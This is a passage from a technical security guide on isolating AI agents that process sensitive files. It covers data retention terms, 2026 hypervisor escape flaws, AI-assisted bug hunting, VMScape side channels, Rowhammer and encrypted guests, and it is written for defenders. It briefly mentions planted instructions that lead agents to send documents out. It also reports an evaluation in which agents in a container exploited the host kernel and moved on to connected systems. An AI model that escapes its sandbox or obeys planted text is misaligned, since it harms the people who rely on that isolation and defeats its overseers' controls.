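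Zero data retention means that the provider doesn't store prompts and replies after answering, but the terms still let it keep some data. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety checks, and may keep the content itself if those checks flag it. OpenAI keeps administrative logs, which record changes to users, keys and settings. Both companies are also introducing arrangements that keep monitoring data in storage the customer controls. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that OpenAI staff cannot read this data. A newsroom that accepts such an arrangement would hold the data itself and have to protect it from burglars and court orders.

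The type of account also matters. Individual Claude subscriptions follow separate terms and cannot get zero data retention. Some organizations use Anthropic's Compliance API to access records of their members' activity. These include transcripts of Claude Code and Cowork sessions on members' own computers, which Anthropic stores for six years by default. A reporter who starts Tails but signs in with an employer's account could therefore leave a record that lasts long after the local session is erased from memory.

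Even over Tor, the account can identify the user, because the provider may be able to link it to an employer or a payment card. OpenAI's terms treat account and billing information separately from prompt content, so deleting the content does not delete that information. Zero data retention makes anonymity even less likely, because the customer has to apply for it and agree to additional terms.

A model on the user's own computer requires no account or payment, leaves no records with a provider, and lets the agent work without any outside connection. But it needs several gigabytes of memory, as the earlier budget showed, and often a graphics card to run at a useful speed. A model small enough for a laptop is also likely to make more mistakes than the best hosted ones, which matters when the reporter can't easily check its summary of a 200-page contract. Organizations with their own servers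 have better options. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used a Chinese model on its own systems while responding to the July break-in.

A local model can still follow planted instructions, so its tools need the same limits as a hosted model's. The reporter could also use different models for different files, keeping the contract on an offline machine with a local model and using a hosted model for public company records that would reveal nothing about the source. But questions to the hosted model could still reveal which company the reporter is investigating.

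## Hypervisor escape

The firewall and the proxy that holds the key run outside the agent's guest, so they work only as long as code in the guest cannot escape. An escape happens when that code becomes able to read the host's memory or run on the host. The code can then copy the key from the proxy, rewrite the firewall's rules and open any file on the computer. In 2026 researchers disclosed at least seven flaws that allow an escape under some conditions, six of them in the host's Linux kernel.

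### What a guest can reach

A guest can attack only the host code that handles something the guest has produced. On a Linux host there are four kinds:

1. Processor virtualization. KVM, the kernel's hypervisor, maintains the guest's memory tables and deals with its exits.
2. Virtual devices. The virtual machine monitor interprets the guest's requests to its disks and network cards. Some hosts move part of this work into the kernel because it is faster there.
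3. Management tools. These include the programs that start and configure guests, and the extras that share folders or a clipboard with them.
4. Network code. Once the monitor has passed on a packet, the host's kernel checks it, routes it and sends it out.

A flaw of the first or fourth kind can give an attacker control of the host's kernel. A flaw in the monitor at first gives the attacker only the monitor's own permissions, which may be few. The location of a flaw therefore matters even when two flaws have the same severity score.

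### ITScape

The security researcher Hyunwoo Kim reported three flaws in KVM in 2026. The first, disclosed in June, affects only computers with Arm processors. Kim's *ITScape* describes a race condition in KVM's emulation of the interrupt translation service, a component that directs signals from devices to the right processor. Two operations at almost the same moment can interfere with each other and make KVM release the same piece of memory twice.

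An attacker needs control of the guest's kernel, which an administrator in the guest normally has. With that control, Kim's demonstration ran commands on the host with full privileges. The published code works only in a test setup, but Kim says a version for real-world use exists and will stay private. The flaw was in kernels from April 2024 until the fix of June 2026, which has to go into the host's kernel. The flaw doesn't affect Arm computers that don't use KVM, so a Mac running SideKernel on Apple's own virtualization software was safe.

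A separate write-up, *ITScape (CVE-2026-46316)*, found that QEMU gave guests the faulty component, as did Firecracker from version 1.13 onwards. The only exception in its tests was urunc, a tool for running very small guests, which has a filter that stops the monitor from creating the component. Without the filter, the component was reachable. Someone who chose Firecracker for its short list of devices could therefore have acquired the faulty component through a routine upgrade.

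### Januscape and Zapscape

Kim's other two flaws depend on nested virtualization, which lets a guest run its own guests. An agent orchestrator in a rented virtual machine might use it to start a disposable virtual machine for each command.

The processor can do only two address translations, which is enough for an ordinary guest. A guest inside another guest needs three: from a program's addresses to the inner guest's memory, then to the outer guest's memory, and then to the host's. KVM therefore merges the last two into a set of "shadow" tables, which it has to keep correct whenever the outer guest changes its own tables.

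KVM needed the old shadow code for every guest on processors that could do only one translation, but ordinary guests on current processors skip it. In SC Media's *Linux bug dormant for 16 years can cause a VM escape*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs explains that nested virtualization sends execution back through this code, and that few people had reviewed the code because the feature is optional.

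The Januscape flaw had been in KVM since August 2010, and the kernel developers merged a fix on 19 June 2026, according to Root.cz's *Januscape*. KVM sometimes reused an existing shadow table because it covered the right block of memory, without checking that it also had the right role. This could leave KVM using memory it had already released. The one-line fix adds the missing check, according to University of Michigan's *Januscape Linux flaw*.

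The flaw affects both Intel and AMD processors. To exploit it, an attacker needs administrator rights in the guest and a host that offers nested virtualization. The code that Kim published in July only crashes the host, but he says an unpublished version takes it over. Google's payment makes this claim credible. Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026) reports an award of $250,000. SecurityWeek's *Google Offering $250,000 for Full VM Escape* gives that amount as the top reward in Google's kvmCTF programme, for a full escape. Contestants reserve time on a guest in a laboratory and try to attack its host with a previously unknown flaw.

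A guest's actions trigger the bug, but the faulty code is in the host's kernel and must be fixed there, as Arnold (2026) explains in *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available*. Ars Technica places the bug on the guest's side of KVM, which could lead a reader to update the wrong system. When Arnold wrote on 11 July, no Ubuntu release had received the fix, which had been public for 22 days. Both Arnold and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-53359* advise turning off nested virtualization in the meantime.

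Zapscape followed on 6 August, in the same shadow code but with a different cause. KVM checked that a table was still valid, then discarded old tables to make room, and carried on even if it had just discarded the one it was using. The fix moves the check to after the discarding. An attacker again needs nested virtualization and control of the guest's kernel. On Intel processors, the attack also requires the host to offer the guest both four-level and five-level memory tables, but this requirement doesn't apply to AMD hosts, according to The Hacker News (2026).

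Kim's public demonstration, on a simulated AMD computer running Linux 7.1.3, creates a file on the host that is owned by the host's administrator. That version fixed Januscape, so a host updated promptly in July was still vulnerable to Zapscape. The Hacker News quotes Kim as saying that the code does not work immediately in a cloud, but Kim writes in *Zapscape* that adapting it "is not a difficult task". The flaw affects kernels from version 5.9 up to the fixed releases, which include 6.12.101, 6.18.42 and 7.1.6.

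A third flaw in nested virtualization appeared in November and affects only AMD hosts. TecAdmin's *CVE-2026-99312 KVM Escape & NoisyTCP CVE-2026-99288* reports that researchers used it to read about 127 GB of memory on a host at the cloud company DigitalOcean and to make a small controlled change. After a certain kind of processor reset, KVM kept using a memory table it had already released. The bug came from an incomplete fix for an earlier flaw in 2022. Linux 7.3.5, 6.18.64 and 6.12.118 contain the fix. Root.cz's *Chyba v KVM na procesorech AMD* lists the same three versions as vulnerable, apparently by mistake.

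TecAdmin says desktop users face little risk because an attacker would first need administrator rights in the user's virtual machine. That is a sensible assessment for people who run only their own programs there, but an AI agent often has those rights, and malware analysts run hostile code on purpose. People who run agents or malware in a virtual machine should treat their desktop computer like a server on which strangers rent virtual machines.

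### PwnEscape

Turning off nested virtualization would not have protected against the most serious flaw of the autumn, which Paulos Yibelo of the security company pwn.ai found while trying to break out of Vercel's Sandbox service. In August, Vercel had offered researchers up to $1 million in total for such escapes. According to ITPro's *This company wants you to break out of its security sandbox*, each customer's code runs in a container, inside a Firecracker microVM, on a physical server that Vercel rents from Amazon's EC2 service. Yibelo received $50,000, the largest single reward, for finding a way through these layers.

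Cybernews' *Massive zero-day* reported that Vercel's chief executive first announced the discovery as a flaw in KVM. Details published in October showed that the bug was in the host kernel's code for handling IPv4 packets, not in KVM or Firecracker.

A packet carries a checksum, a number that lets the receiver detect damage. To save work, a guest can leave the checksum blank and tell the host where to write it. The host's kernel checked the packet's header and later wrote the checksum where the guest had specified, even if that was inside the header. This could change the header's stated length. The kernel then used the false length, read past the end of the packet and sent out the contents of neighbouring memory. Desde Linux's *PwnEscape* classifies this as a time-of-check to time-of-use error, in which a program checks a value and then uses it after it has changed.

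The researchers demonstrated two different things that early reports tended to merge. On Vercel's production service, they read memory belonging to the host, about 32 bytes per packet according to Gerke's *Kritische Sicherheitslücke im Linux-Kernel*. That is the length of a 256-bit encryption key, and an attacker can send many packets, but what each one leaks depends on what is next to it in memory. The researchers gained full control of a host only on their own laboratory machines, as Clubic's *Alerte maximale dans le cloud* points out. The bounty notice quoted by Cybernews had described reading, changing and running code in other customers' systems.

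The laboratory set-up was also less secure than a normal one. Yibelo ran Firecracker 1.16.1 directly as the host's administrator, according to iTnews. Firecracker comes with a program called the jailer, which starts Firecracker with few privileges, restricts it to one part of the file system and filters its system calls. Without the jailer, code that took over Firecracker immediately had administrator access to the host.

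The jailer would have limited the last step of that demonstration, in which Firecracker ran a function the attacker had chosen, but it might not have stopped an attack on the kernel. By that point the exploit could already read and write the host's memory, and Cybernews' *Critical Linux kernel vulnerability leads to full KVM escape* reports that the researchers had made small controlled changes to the kernel's memory. An attacker who can alter the kernel may be able to remove the restrictions the jailer relies on. This is an inference from the published account, since the demonstration ended with the function running in Firecracker.

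Sources disagree about what privileges an attacker needs inside the guest. Cybernews says none, while Clubic says elevated ones. The Linux kernel team scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10, and Red Hat, Amazon and SUSE scored it 8.8 because they assumed the attacker needs some privileges. The difference hardly matters for an agent that is administrator in its guest. All of them agree that the attacker must already be running code in the guest, so nobody could use the flaw simply by sending packets to a server from the internet.

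Amazon Web Services stated on 15 October that EC2, Lambda and Fargate were not affected and that their customers needed to do nothing. It also listed kernels from 4.4 to 6.18 as affected. Vercel's service runs on EC2 hardware, but Vercel probably rents whole physical servers and supplies its own host kernel, which Amazon's statement would not cover.

The fix, which reached the main version of Linux on 14 October, drops packets whose checksum would fall inside the header. Gerke traces the flaw to a kernel from 2008. According to Gerke, Michael S. Tsirkin, the developer responsible for the fix, regards it as an extra safeguard, with a broader check of the guest's packet information still to come. Amazon Linux, Debian and Proxmox had released corrected kernels by the end of October, while SUSE and Ubuntu were still working on some of theirs. Host operators have to install the new kernel and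 restart. Among German hosting companies, Netcup began restarting its servers, and Hetzner put a temporary filter in front of the faulty code.

A KVM guest without a virtual network card cannot send the packets needed to exploit the flaw, so Cybernews overstates the problem when it concludes that KVM guests "were never truly isolated". No one has publicly confirmed an attack that used the flaw.

### Virtual devices and guest tools

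The other flaws of 2026 were in code that imitates or speeds up devices. Vghost is in vhost, the part of the Linux kernel that handles virtual device requests in place of the monitor. It lets an ordinary user on the host become administrator. In one set-up, a guest can also use it to write to the host's memory and take over the monitor, according to The Hacker News' *AI-Found Linux Kernel Flaw Gives Local Users Root* (2026). It affected nearly ten years of kernel versions. Tencent's Zhuque Lab found it, released a fix on 3 August and published the details in October, but a user who followed only the news about KVM could easily have missed it.

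In April the security company Calif had published an escape from QEMU and from UTM, a QEMU-based program for Macs and iPhones. *QEMU and UTM Escape* (Ryan A., 2026) presents it as part of a series in which people and AI models looked for flaws together. Mac users who avoided Kim's KVM flaws were still exposed to this escape if they used UTM.

The flaw in Firecracker's optional PCI code, described earlier, is another escape risk. Users can avoid it by updating Firecracker or by leaving PCI off, which prevents the guest from reaching the faulty code.

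Three flaws in VMware's products have been used in confirmed attacks, unlike the flaws above. Broadcom, VMware's owner, said in March 2025 that it had information suggesting attackers had already used them. One flaw, in a direct communication channel between guest and host, let an administrator in the guest run code in the monitor's process. A second, in the shared folder feature, leaked memory from that process. The third let code in the process write to the host's kernel and so escape its sandbox. Between them, the flaws affected VMware's server hypervisor, ESXi, and its desktop programs, Workstation and Fusion. Broadcom released updates but offered no workaround.

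The attackers needed the third flaw because VMware confines its monitor much as Firecracker's jailer does. Running the monitor without privileges made the attack harder but did not prevent it. The shared folder flaw shows how sharing exposes extra host code to attack.

### AI-assisted discovery

Pwn.ai's researchers found PwnEscape in three days, using an automated research system in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reasoning. The flaw had gone unreported for 18 years. The researchers paid less than $700 to use the model, far less than the $50,000 reward. That figure excludes their own time, and Clubic reports that they steered the search, tested its ideas and confirmed the results.

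Rediscovering the flaw was faster. Adel Ka, who works on security at Perplexity AI, reported doing it in under two hours after seeing a picture of the bounty notice, using an AI assistant and one word, "VirtIO", as a hint. Keeping a flaw's details secret therefore protects users less than it used to, and attackers can learn far more from a published fix than from a one-word hint.

In July, Krell predicted that automated analysis would find more bugs that were 10 or 15 years old over the following 12 to 18 months. PwnEscape, an even older bug, became public about three months later.

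Kim's flaws require control of the guest's kernel, but he notes that an attacker without it could first use a flaw that makes an ordinary user administrator, such as Dirty Frag. iTnews' *Low-privileged accounts on unpatched systems as good as root* reports that an unreleased OpenAI model found 948 such flaws in Linux in October, at about $1,279 each, after examining roughly 7% of the kernel. A similar run in July had found 166 at about $3,094 each. Running the agent as an ordinary user in its guest is still worthwhile, but it no longer makes an escape flaw much harder to use.

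SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark published in March 2026, measures whether AI models can break out of containers with known weaknesses. In July, during an internal OpenAI evaluation, agents in a container adapted a public exploit for a known flaw in the host's kernel, gained administrator access to the host, and moved on to connected systems. An agent may therefore attempt an escape with code it produces itself, with no hostile document involved.

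### Which defence helps against which flaw

The following table compares four changes to a virtual machine's configuration. The entries follow from where each flaw is, and nobody has tested most of the combinations.

| Flaw | Nested virtualization off | Fewer virtual devices | No network card | Unprivileged monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITScape (CVE-2026-46316) | No effect | Blocks it if the monitor never creates the faulty component | No effect | No effect once the attacker controls the kernel |
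| Januscape (CVE-2026-53359) | Blocks it | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Zapscape (CVE-2026-64561) | Blocks it | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| November AMD flaw (CVE-2026-99312) | Blocks it | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999) | No effect | No effect while a network card remains | Blocks it | Limits the version shown in the laboratory |
| Firecracker's PCI flaw (CVE-2026-5747) | No effect | Blocks it if PCI is off | No effect | Limits the damage |

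Nested virtualization is the easiest feature to give up. Many current Linux hosts enable it by default, but few people who run a single agent need it. It matters if the orchestrator starts its own microVMs inside a virtual machine. Those microVMs can run directly on the host instead, but the orchestrator then needs a way to request them from the host, which carries the risks that Qubes users face when they let an agent manage guests.

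Removing the network card suits the analyst better than the reporter. An agent that uses a hosted model needs a connection, but a separate guest that runs its tools does not, because the orchestrator can send that guest files and commands over a virtual socket. The socket is also a virtual device backed by host code, so the guest can still reach some of the host's code, but not its large body of packet-handling code.

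Updating the host and restarting it fixes every flaw in the table. The host keeps using the old kernel until it restarts, so waiting for a guest to finish a week-long task delays the fix by a week. Updating the guest's kernel doesn't fix any of these flaws. Version numbers can be misleading because distributions often add a fix to an older version without adopting the new number, so the University of Michigan advises checking the package's list of changes.

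A kernel update installed during a session on a home-made live system disappears at shutdown, so the user has to build or download a new image.

Updates also arrive late. Debian's main releases were still vulnerable to Zapscape on 6 August, when Kim published his demonstration, although the fix had been public for 16 days. Several Ubuntu releases still lacked the November AMD fix eight days after corrected kernels came out. During these gaps, an attacker can study the fix before the user can install it. It is safer to stop opening hostile files until the update arrives, if the work allows it, or at least to turn off the affected feature.

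A dedicated computer is the only measure that helps against undiscovered flaws. It limits what an attacker gains from an escape, though it does not prevent one. If an analyst's laptop holds only malware samples and no saved passwords, an escape exposes nothing else. The laptop should not share a network with the analyst's other machines, because a compromised host can attack them directly. After a suspected escape, the analyst can no longer trust the laptop, including its firmware.

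### PwnEscape and the Qubes network guest

Qubes runs on Xen instead of KVM, so flaws in KVM's own code don't affect it, though Xen has had serious flaws too. PwnEscape is a better test of the Qubes design because the flaw was in ordinary Linux network code, which Qubes also uses.

On a typical KVM host, the kernel that processes the guest's packets also controls the host's memory, disks and other guests. Qubes separates these jobs. A guest's packets go to a network guest, usually through a firewall guest, and dom0 never handles them. A packet that exploited a flaw in Linux's packet handling would therefore corrupt the memory of the firewall guest or the network guest. The attacker would see which addresses the user's other guests contact and could read any unencrypted traffic. To reach dom0 or the reporter's documents, they would still need a flaw in Xen or in one of those other guests.

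This is an inference from the design, as no published account of PwnEscape describes a test on Qubes. The flaw may not be reachable on Qubes, because Qubes passes packets between guests with Xen's own network driver rather than virtio. The separation also depends on the IOMMU, because the network guest controls a real network card.

In the five-guest arrangement described earlier, neither the disposable guest that opens the PDF nor the orchestration guest has a network connection. Code hidden in the PDF would have to take over the orchestration guest and then the secrets guest, which does have a connection, before it could send a malformed packet.

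A KVM user can build something similar by assigning the real network card to a separate guest and connecting the agent's guest to that guest. But if the two guests connect through an ordinary virtual network on the host, the host's kernel still handles every packet, and part of the benefit is lost. Qubes benefits more because Xen lets one guest provide a network connection directly to another.

### Counts and probabilities

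The number of published Linux kernel flaws is a poor guide to the probability of escape from any one virtual machine. Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* cites a count of 5,976 published in roughly the first nine months of 2026, or more than 20 a day. But the kernel's developers assign a CVE number to almost any bug fix that might affect security, and most of the bugs are in drivers and features that a guest cannot reach.

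Far fewer flaws lead to an escape, and their number depends on the configuration. Of the six kernel flaws described here, only Vghost might affect an AMD desktop running KVM with no nested virtualization and no network card in the guest, and then only in one set-up. ITScape needs an Arm processor, three others need nested virtualization, and PwnEscape needs a network card. The same computer with nested virtualization and a network card in the guest would have been exposed to four or five of the six.

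A low count can be just as misleading. In June 2026 a search of the public records would have found nothing about Januscape or PwnEscape, although both had been in the kernel for well over a decade. The number of published flaws depends on how hard people have looked as well as on how bad the code is. Google's $250,000 reward, Vercel's contest and cheaper AI searches all raised the count for KVM hosts in 2026. A less popular hypervisor might have a lower count only because fewer people have examined it.

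*AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) compares five products that isolate AI-written code on six measures, including published flaws, update speed and how thoroughly developers test the software with malformed input. It concludes that no single measure is enough to rank them. Types of isolation, such as containers and microVMs, differed clearly, but products of the same type differed less clearly.

The risk of an escape depends on the attacker as well as the hypervisor's flaws. An attacker must have a working exploit, choose to use it on this particular guest, and do so before the host has the fix. In the debate over Vercel's reward, one engineer claimed that an escape like Yibelo's would fetch $1 million on the black market. At that price, an attacker would probably save it for a cloud provider or a government. If the real cost is closer to $700 and a few days of work, a reporter with one valuable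 source becomes a plausible target. Nobody has published data on how often such people face escape attempts.

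## Hardware side channels and memory faults

Code in a guest can sometimes learn a secret from the host without escaping. Guests on one computer share its processor, caches and memory chips, and a program can infer what another is doing from small differences in speed. Separately, heavy use of one row of cells in a memory chip can change the data in the next row. Software can reduce both problems, but the flaws are in hardware that the user usually can't replace.

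### How a timing difference reveals a secret

A processor can add two numbers in one tick of its clock, called a cycle, but fetching a number from main memory takes a few hundred cycles. Processors therefore keep recently used data in caches, small, fast memories on the chip. The fastest, called L1, returns data in about five cycles. Each core (an independent processing unit) has its own L1 cache, and the cores usually share a larger, slower cache.

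A program can infer what is in the cache by timing its own reads. Suppose two programs share a table with 256 entries, spaced so that the cache holds each entry separately. The first program looks up the entry whose number equals a secret byte. If the byte is 83, entry 83 is now in the cache. The second program then times a read of every entry. Entry 83 takes tens of cycles and the others take hundreds, so the second program can identify the byte without reading it. Repeating this for each of the 32 bytes in a 256-bit key would reveal the whole key.

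A processor may perform a memory lookup that depends on a secret even when the programmer has carefully avoided writing one. At a branch in a program, the next instruction depends on an earlier result. Waiting for that result could waste hundreds of cycles, so the processor predicts the outcome from past ones and carries on, which is called speculative execution. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results and takes the right path, but the data it fetched on the wrong path stays in the cache, where another program can detect it by timing memory accesses. Processor makers can't simply remove branch prediction, which *Exploiting Inaccurate Branch History in Side-Channel Attacks* (Zhu and Biondi, 2025) describes as a cornerstone of processor performance.

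### Spectre and L1 Terminal Fault

Google researchers disclosed Spectre in January 2018, and other researchers have since found dozens of related flaws, according to CSO Online's *VMScape Spectre BTI attack breaks VM isolation on AMD and Intel CPUs*. In the simplest form of Spectre, the attacker targets a program that checks whether a position is inside a list before reading it. After many valid positions, the processor predicts that the check will pass. If the attacker then supplies a position outside the list, the processor briefly reads whatever is there before the check fails. In another form, called branch target injection or Spectre v2, the attacker causes the processor to predict the wrong destination for a jump, so the victim program briefly runs a piece of its own code at the wrong time.

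L1 Terminal Fault, disclosed in August 2018, was a more direct threat to virtual machines on Intel processors. When a page table entry marks a page as absent, the processor should stop the memory access. Affected processors first searched the L1 cache using the address in the entry, without applying the hypervisor's second translation to that address. A guest's kernel writes its own page tables, so it could learn data that the host or another guest had recently used on the same core. To prevent this, hypervisors began emptying the L1 cache before returning to a guest. Intel's later processors do not have the flaw.

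### VMScape

The best measurements of a current leak from host to guest come from VMScape, which researchers at ETH Zurich published in September 2025. In the attack, an ordinary program without administrator rights in a KVM guest leaks data from QEMU, which runs on the host in its default configuration.

Processor makers had already stopped guests from influencing branch predictions in the host's kernel, but QEMU runs outside the kernel as an ordinary process. When a guest uses its virtual disk, QEMU may run next on the same core, with a branch predictor that the guest has just trained. Linux cleared the predictor when switching between processes, but a guest runs in the same process as QEMU, so the predictor was not cleared. A malicious guest could therefore steer QEMU into part of QEMU's own code that left traces of a secret in the shared cache.

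The abstract in Semiconductor Engineering's *New Spectre Branch Target Injection, Spectre-BTI, Attack Primitives On CPUs (ETH Zurich)* reports such weaknesses on AMD processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5 and on Intel's Coffee Lake. On a Zen 4 host, the researchers' program read QEMU's memory at 32 bytes per second, and they used it to extract a disk encryption key. Daily Security Review's *VMScape Attack Bypasses Hypervisor Isolation on AMD and Intel CPUs* reports that the program read 98.7% of bytes correctly and that 43% of complete attacks succeeded.

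Daily Security Review also lists Intel's newer Raptor Cove and Gracemont cores as unaffected. However, Linux kernel documentation's *VMSCAPE* lists processors from the Alder Lake generation onwards, some of which contain Gracemont cores, as affected if they have a related weakness in how they record past branches. The owner of a laptop with one of these processors can check a Linux status file on the host to see whether the processor is vulnerable and whether the fix is active.

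VMScape reads the memory of the attacker's own guest's monitor, which has access to everything in that guest. Linux kernel documentation therefore warns that an ordinary program in a guest may be able to use the monitor to attack the guest's own kernel. An agent without administrator rights might use this to obtain a key that belongs to another user account in the same guest. A key in a separate secrets guest is safer because that guest has its own QEMU process, and VMScape does not directly read another guest's memory.

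Solar Designer (2025), in *CVE-2025-40300 / VMScape*, points out that VMScape does not affect Xen, and so does not affect Qubes. He quotes a Xen developer who attributes this to the indirect way Xen's guests communicate with dom0. This indirectness makes an attack harder, but the main protection is that Xen treats dom0 much like another guest and already clears the branch predictor when it switches between guests.

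Linux now clears the branch predictor after a guest runs and before its monitor runs. The ETH researchers found the slowdown marginal in common use. In *VMSCAPE optimization for BHI variant*, Gupta (2025) measured network transfers between guest and host on a recent Intel server. The worst of 21 tests was 12.5% slower with the fix, but nine changed by 1% or less and one was 3.5% faster, so differences of a few percent may be due to chance. For newer Intel processors, Gupta proposed clearing only the record of recent branches, which reduced the largest slowdown to 3.8%. Either version would hardly slow an agent that uses a hosted model.

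### One key and one gigabyte

At VMScape's measured rate, the time to leak some data is its size in bytes divided by 32.

| Data | Size | Time at 32 bytes per second |
|---|---|---|
| One 256-bit key | 32 bytes | 1 second |
| Text of a 200-page contract, at 2,000 characters a page | 400,000 bytes | About 3.5 hours |
| 1 GB of memory | 1,000,000,000 bytes | About 362 days |

An attacker could not copy a computer's entire memory this way, but often needs only a key. For example, someone who has the key to an encrypted disk and later seizes the laptop can read everything on the disk.

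The calculation leaves out the time needed to find the secret. SecurityWeek's *VMScape* reports that the researchers took 1,092 seconds, or about 18 minutes, to locate and leak the disk key, while Daily Security Review gives a total of just under 13 minutes. In both accounts, preparing and searching took far longer than the one second needed to read 32 bytes. If each attempt takes 1,092 seconds and succeeds 43% of the time, an attacker needs an average of 1/0.43 ≈ 2.3 attempts, which take about 42 minutes.

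If an attacker reads each byte correctly with probability 0.987, independently of the others, the chance of reading a 32-byte key without error is 0.987^32, or about 66%. The attacker can reread the key and compare the results. At the same error rate, about 13 million bytes would be wrong in 1 GB of data.

These are laboratory figures from an unpatched host running software the researchers knew well. A different version of QEMU or a busier machine could slow or prevent the attack. But 42 minutes is short for an agent left running overnight, and hostile code in the guest can keep trying.

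### Processor advisories in 2026

VMScape has a fix, but processor makers kept announcing related flaws throughout 2026. *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Google Cloud told customers in November about three flaws in AMD's fifth-generation EPYC server processors. An attacker running code on the same core may be able to infer data from other processes or from the kernel. AMD had disclosed two of the flaws for older processors in 2025. It had told Xen's developers that these processors' Zen 5 design was not vulnerable to those two flaws, but has now corrected that statement.

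Google had already protected guests from one another and the host from its guests. Customers still had to protect programs inside each guest by installing a corrected kernel and then stopping and starting the virtual machine. Restarting only the guest's operating system was not enough, because the kernel would not receive the updated processor information needed to turn on the fix. By 12 November, Debian had fixed the newest flaw only in its unstable branch, although AMD's processor update had been public since 23 September. Neither Google nor AMD reported any attacks. These flaws matter to someone who keeps the orchestrator, its key and a hostile file in one rented guest, because Google's protection between guests doesn't separate them from one another.

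A flaw disclosed in May affects the cache of decoded instructions in AMD's older Zen 2 processors. An attacker could use it to corrupt instructions that run with higher privileges, according to Tenable's *CVE-2025-54518*. OpenNET's *Уязвимость в CPU AMD Zen 2, позволяющая повысить привилегии и обойти изоляцию* (roughly, a Zen 2 flaw that allows higher privileges and bypasses isolation) says that the flaw might let a guest reach the host, and that Xen is affected. Qubes users with a Zen 2 laptop therefore needed a fix, even though VMScape had not affected them. AMD had fixed the Ryzen desktop and laptop models the previous autumn, but left the fix for the EPYC 7002 server series to operating system developers.

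AMD's *Safe RET Interrupt Vulnerability* (2026) describes a gap in Linux's defence against an earlier speculative-execution flaw. An MIT researcher demonstrated it on Zen 1 and Zen 2, and suggested that Zen 3 and Zen 4 might also be affected. In September the VUSec research group disclosed Branch Target Reuse, a Spectre v2 attack on Intel, AMD and Arm processors. According to Kovacs's *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks* (2026), it targets just-in-time compilers, which translate a program into processor instructions while it runs. Web browsers, many language runtimes and the operating system's kernel contain such compilers, so an agent that runs scripts and opens web pages uses them constantly.

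### Rowhammer

Rowhammer is a memory fault that changes stored data rather than only leaking it. Main memory stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. The charge drains away, so the memory system refreshes every row many times a second. Reading one row many times in quick succession disturbs the neighbouring rows, and if a cell there loses enough charge before its next refresh, its bit flips. The attacker never writes to the row where the bit flips and may have no permission to read it.

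A single bit flip can be serious if it hits a page table. An entry that pointed to one of the attacker's pages may then point to another program's page, or to a page table that the attacker can then rewrite. A flip in the hypervisor's tables could in principle break the separation between guests.

Modern memory chips detect heavily used rows and refresh their neighbours early, but researchers have repeatedly found access patterns that bypass this protection. *Phoenix* (Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues, 2026), published by a group from ETH Zurich and Google in September 2025, demonstrates a bypass for DDR5, the type of memory in most recent computers. SecurityWeek's *Rowhammer Attack Demonstrated Against DDR5* reports that the attack worked on 15 memory modules from SK Hynix, the largest manufacturer, and gave an ordinary program administrator rights in under two minutes. Google's *Supporting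 Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* calls this the first such exploit on a standard desktop computer with DDR5.

Phoenix shows that the on-die error correction inside DDR5 chips is not enough to stop Rowhammer. The researchers tested only one AMD Zen 4 platform, so Phoenix does not show how vulnerable other manufacturers' modules are. Tom's Hardware's *Modern memory is still vulnerable to Rowhammer vulnerabilities* says that the ordinary error correction used in servers doesn't help either, but the ETH team's statement, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), covers only the on-die kind.

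Graphics cards are also vulnerable to Rowhammer. *GPUHammer* (2025) demonstrated the attack on an Nvidia A6000, a GDDR6 workstation card that cloud companies also rent out. It flipped bits in the weights of AI models, which made the models less accurate. A single flipped bit can change a weight enormously if it is part of the number's exponent. In a common 16-bit format, 0.5 has the exponent bits 01110, and flipping the first bit gives 11110, which changes the weight to 32,768.

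Nvidia's recommended defence, error correction, worked against GPUHammer. The card stores one check byte for every 16 bytes of data, which lets it correct one wrong bit and detect two. Three wrong bits can cause a false correction. GPUHammer produced only about 16 bit flips per gigabyte, so two were very unlikely to fall in the same 16 bytes.

Error correction is no longer a sufficient defence. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested four Nvidia workstation cards and produced between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte with error correction off. These included 387 pairs of flips that error correction could detect but not repair, and two triples that it could miss. With error correction on, the A6000 suffered about one uncorrectable error an hour, each of which made the card unusable until someone reset it. Even then, the researchers gained administrator rights on the host. They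 could exploit even errors that the card detected, because it kept running for about 10 milliseconds afterwards.

In both cases, the attacker must be able to run programs on the graphics card. This is another reason to keep the card on the host and let the agent query the model over the network. An agent that can only send text to a model server cannot directly choose which rows of the card's memory the server reads, or how often.

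### Data left in graphics memory

A graphics card can also reveal one user's data to the next without any flipped bits, because a program may leave data in the card's own memory when it finishes. Drivers normally clear the main graphics memory before giving it to another program, but they have not always cleared the small working memories inside the chip. In January 2024 the security company Trail of Bits disclosed such a flaw, called LeftoverLocals, in some Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination graphics chips. An attacker's program could read what another program had left behind on the same chip, and the researchers used the flaw to reconstruct a language model's answers to another user.

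If two guests take turns with an assigned graphics card, the card may still hold the first guest's documents or model conversation when the second one starts. Deleting the first guest does not clear the card. The user should confirm that the card resets between guests, or shut the computer down completely before reassigning it. Tails, a live system, overwrites freed main memory, but users can't rely on it to clear a separate graphics card, whose memory loses its contents only after the power goes off.

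### Encrypted guests

Confidential computing encrypts a guest's memory with a key that the processor keeps from the hypervisor. The processor can also produce a signed statement, called an attestation, about which software the guest started with. AMD's version is called SEV-SNP, and Intel's is called TDX. An older Intel feature, SGX, protects part of a program instead of a whole guest. Nvidia has a version for graphics cards.

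A newsroom that rents a server could use the attestation to check the guest before sending it a leaked document. If everything works, the cloud company's software can start or stop the guest and carry its network traffic, but can't read the document in memory.

Encrypted memory does not stop planted text from misleading the agent into sending the document out, because the agent inside the guest still reads the document unencrypted. Confidential computing also does little for the reporter with a possibly compromised laptop, because the versions that protect a whole guest are found mainly in server processors.

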